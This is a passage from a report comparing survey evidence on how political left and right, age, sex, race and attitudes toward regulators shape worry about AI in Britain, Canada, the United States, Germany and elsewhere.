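|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 / 1.5 | 46% / 37% | 24% / 9% |
| Deciding who gets welfare benefits | −0.6 / 0.2 | 50% / 38% | 23% / 8% |
| Judging whether a borrower will repay | −0.1 / 0.4 | 46% / 37% | 24% / 13% |
| Robots that care for people | −0.1 / 0.0 | 62% / 44% | 27% / 23% |
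| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 / −0.4 | 47% / 32% | 16% / 8% |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 / −0.7 | 60% / 47% | 28% / 23% |

People on the left were more worried than people on the right about job losses and discrimination in every comparison, but they did not see fewer benefits. For mental health chatbots, 36% of the left and 35% of the right saw a benefit, while 68% of the left and 59% of the right were concerned.

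People on the left worried more about particular harms, but they were not always more negative overall. The two groups had the same score on driverless cars, even though the left was 13 points more likely to worry about lost jobs.

Sippy and colleagues also found that people with authoritarian views were 0.9 points more favorable to facial recognition in policing than people with libertarian views, a wider gap than any between left and right. But they were 0.5 points less favorable to driverless cars. People seem to have judged AI by what it would be used for, so someone who wants a stronger police force can welcome facial recognition and dislike driverless cars.

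After adjusting for ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education, the researchers still found that people with right-wing views were more positive about nearly every use, but they call the association fairly weak. The comparison also leaves out the middle third of the public, which makes the gaps look wider than they would be between the left-wing and right-wing halves. None of the eight uses involves AI escaping human control, so we can't tell from the survey whether left and right in Britain disagree about catastrophe.

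The positions of British party leaders don't obviously explain the left's concern. Labour, the main party of the left, has governed since July 2024 and has promoted AI as a way to improve public services and productivity. The people surveyed may not have heard much about those plans, but left-wing voters who took cues from Labour would have had little reason to worry more than Conservatives.

Britain also differs from the United States, where the right was more concerned about AI than the left until 2024. The comparison is rough because the British survey groups people by their values, not their party, and asks about particular uses of AI.

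### Canada

Comparing Canada with the United States is another way to test whether the left is naturally more worried about AI. In the survey by Borwein and colleagues, people who expected AI to replace workers leaned toward the left-wing New Democrats in Canada but toward Trump in the United States. Canadians were also more likely than Americans to expect this.

In both the United States and Canada, people who expected AI to make workers better at their jobs leaned toward the Democrats or the Liberals, the parties that Borwein and colleagues associate with educated, urban winners of the knowledge economy. Worried voters leaned toward whichever rival party appealed to workers. Respondents reported their votes in the 2020 and 2021 elections, which took place before most people had an opinion about AI, so they can't have chosen their party because of it. The questions about AI covered only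 its economic effects, so the pattern may not extend to fears of losing control of it.

### What people want from AI services and regulators

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024, asking them to rate from 1 to 7 how important four features were when choosing an AI service. Americans gave higher ratings than Germans to accuracy (6.0 against 5.1), preventing harmful content (5.7 against 5.3) and reducing bias (5.5 against 4.8). The two groups gave about the same rating to the fourth feature, promoting positive social values.

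In both Germany and the United States, people on the left cared more than people on the right about the first three features. Green supporters cared more than other Germans about reducing bias, as Democrats did compared with other Americans, but the German gap was about a third of a point wider, even though online speech was a more partisan subject in the United States. This is the best evidence that left and right differ in the same direction across countries, but it concerns what people want AI systems to do, not how dangerous they think AI is.

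Trust in regulators also divides left and right, and which side is more trusting depends on the regulator. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports surveys from early 2025, soon after Trump returned to office. In 15 of the 22 countries where Pew asked about ideology, people on the right were more likely than people on the left to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. The surveys also covered India, Indonesia and Kenya, but Pew did not ask about ideology there.

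| Who trusts whom to regulate AI | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Australians trust the United States | 15% | 53% |
| Spaniards trust the United States | 21% | 45% |
| Dutch people trust the European Union | 85% | 61% |

In Germany, 43% of AfD supporters trusted the European Union on AI, compared with 78% of other people. This gap is among the widest, so it isn't typical.

People's general opinion of a regulator made a similar or larger difference. In Turkey, 57% of those who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who did not. In Poland, 61% of people with a favorable view of the European Union trusted it on AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavorable view. Most people probably already had an opinion of the United States or the European Union before anyone asked them about AI, and they applied it to the new subject.

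A party could therefore affect how its supporters receive warnings about AI without mentioning AI. If the European Union issued a warning, AfD supporters would probably doubt it more than other Germans would, because their party has taught them to distrust the EU. This supports the view that people judge a warning by its source, although none of these surveys tested a warning.

### Age, sex, education and experience

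General concern about AI varies more between countries than between left and right in the British survey, where the widest gap was 18 points. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reported that, across 25 countries, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life ranged from 50% in the United States and Italy to 16% in South Korea, with Japan at 28% and India at 19%. Italians were as concerned as Americans, although Italian politicians had said little about AI.

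In 18 of the 25 countries, older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned about AI, the reverse of the pattern in recent American polls. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and older. In many countries, women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned, and people with less education were generally more concerned than people with more.

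More recent British figures show a similar pattern by age and sex. In June 2026, 38% of adults told Britain's official statistics agency, the ONS, that AI brought more risks than benefits, and 13% said it brought more benefits than risks. Forty-seven percent of people aged 16 to 29 and 41% of men expected AI to benefit them, compared with 36% of all adults. In a five-country survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, women and people with lower incomes were substantially more concerned about AI's negative effects than respondents in general.

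Politics matters least for views on regulation. In the British Social Attitudes survey, 76% of people on the left and 70% on the right said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. Digital skills and household income were more strongly related to these views than political orientation. In the German and American survey, women rated preventing harmful content about half a point higher than men did, when other characteristics were equal.

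Race mattered as much as ideology on some questions. In Britain, 57% of Black people were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the public. That 18-point gap is as large as the gap between left and right over whether the technology would lead to false accusations. Black people are more likely to be misidentified, which gives them a direct reason to worry, whatever their politics.

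### Which explanation fits best

The comparison most clearly weakens the idea that worldview alone decides who worries more about AI. The left was more worried in Britain and, about jobs, in Canada, while the right was more worried in the United States until 2024. Worldview better predicts which harms people notice. The British left worried much more than the right about discrimination, as Kahan would expect of people who care about equality, and the left in both Germany and the United States cared more about reducing bias in AI systems.

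The evidence that party leaders shape opinion is less direct. Their influence best explains why the American parties traded places, and no similar reversal is visible in countries where parties have said little about the issue. But a gap can exist without their influence. American Republicans were already more concerned than Democrats in 2021, before national leaders had taken sides, and the left and right in Britain differed by up to 18 points on job losses. Leaders may therefore widen or reverse an existing difference more often than they create one.

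A weak divide abroad isn't always evidence for this view. Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI in 2025, compared with 47% of Americans, so few voters in India or Kenya could have learned a party's position on AI even if it had one.

Several of these cases also fit a pattern in which people worry less about AI when their own party is in power. In the United States, Democrats replaced Republicans as the more worried party after Trump succeeded Biden. In Canada in 2023, voters who were more optimistic about AI and work leaned toward the governing Liberals. Poushter and colleagues found that in many countries, people's trust in their own country to regulate AI was related to their party or to their support for the governing coalition. Britain is the exception, since the left was more concerned under a Labour government, though many people with left-wing views don't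 support Labour.

Few researchers have asked the same question about AI's dangers in several countries and compared left and right in each, so these conclusions rely on surveys that differ in wording, date and method. The meaning of "left" also varies by country. In Japan and South Korea, for example, Pew Research Center measured ideology on a scale from progressive to conservative.

An election that changes the government in a country where parties have said little about AI would be a better test. Pollsters could ask about AI's dangers shortly before the vote and again a year later. If supporters of the incoming party became less worried and supporters of the outgoing party became more worried, loyalty to whoever governs would explain part of the American reversal, and a party could change its voters' worries about AI without campaigning on the issue.
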